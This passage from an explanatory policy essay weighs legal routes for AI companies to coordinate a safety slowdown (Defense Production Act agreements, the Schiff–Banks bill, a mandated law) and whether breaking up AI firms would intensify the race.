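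Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers another route by protecting voluntary agreements that the president initiates. The attorney general must first find that an agreement is necessary for national defense and that nothing less restrictive would work. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that President Trump has used this power twice in his second term, for munitions and nuclear energy.

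| Way to slow down | Who sets the terms | Government's role | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company acts alone | Each company | None | Whatever the company announces |
| Private agreement under current law | The companies | May sue | Possibly nothing |
| Schiff–Banks bill | The companies | Receives notice and may sue | The notice is secret |
| Defense Production Act | The companies and federal agencies | Must approve in advance | Ordinarily the full agreement |
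| A law that requires a slowdown | Congress | Enforces it | The law |

Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. A law would also be better for smaller competitors, who could argue against it in public before it passed. But it would give the government more power than a private agreement would. For that reason, someone who worries mainly about officials may prefer the Schiff–Banks bill, while anyone more concerned about the large companies should prefer the law.

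### Whether more competitors would race harder

The main safety objection to breaking up AI companies is that more competitors might race harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading laboratories' reluctance to slow down alone as a prisoner's dilemma. Adding competitors makes an agreement harder to keep. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, there is a 59% chance that five developers all keep it, but only a 35% chance that ten do. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because the first company to break the promise would give the others a reason to follow.

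Antitrust's effect on the AI race depends on the remedy. Separating cloud companies from model developers changes who finances the race more than how many companies are in it. A developer that lost its parent company's advertising profits might have to slow down, or it might release products sooner because it needed the money. Nondiscrimination duties are more likely to add competitors, since they make it easier for a new company to get chips.

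A binding compute cap would weaken the objection that more developers would intensify the race, because a sixth developer would face the same limit as the first five. The objection is much stronger if governments break up the leading companies and rely on voluntary promises to control the pace. Public compute adds the least to the race, at least at its present scale. A few thousand chips shared by hundreds of research teams can't produce a competitor to OpenAI, but they could help those teams check whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.
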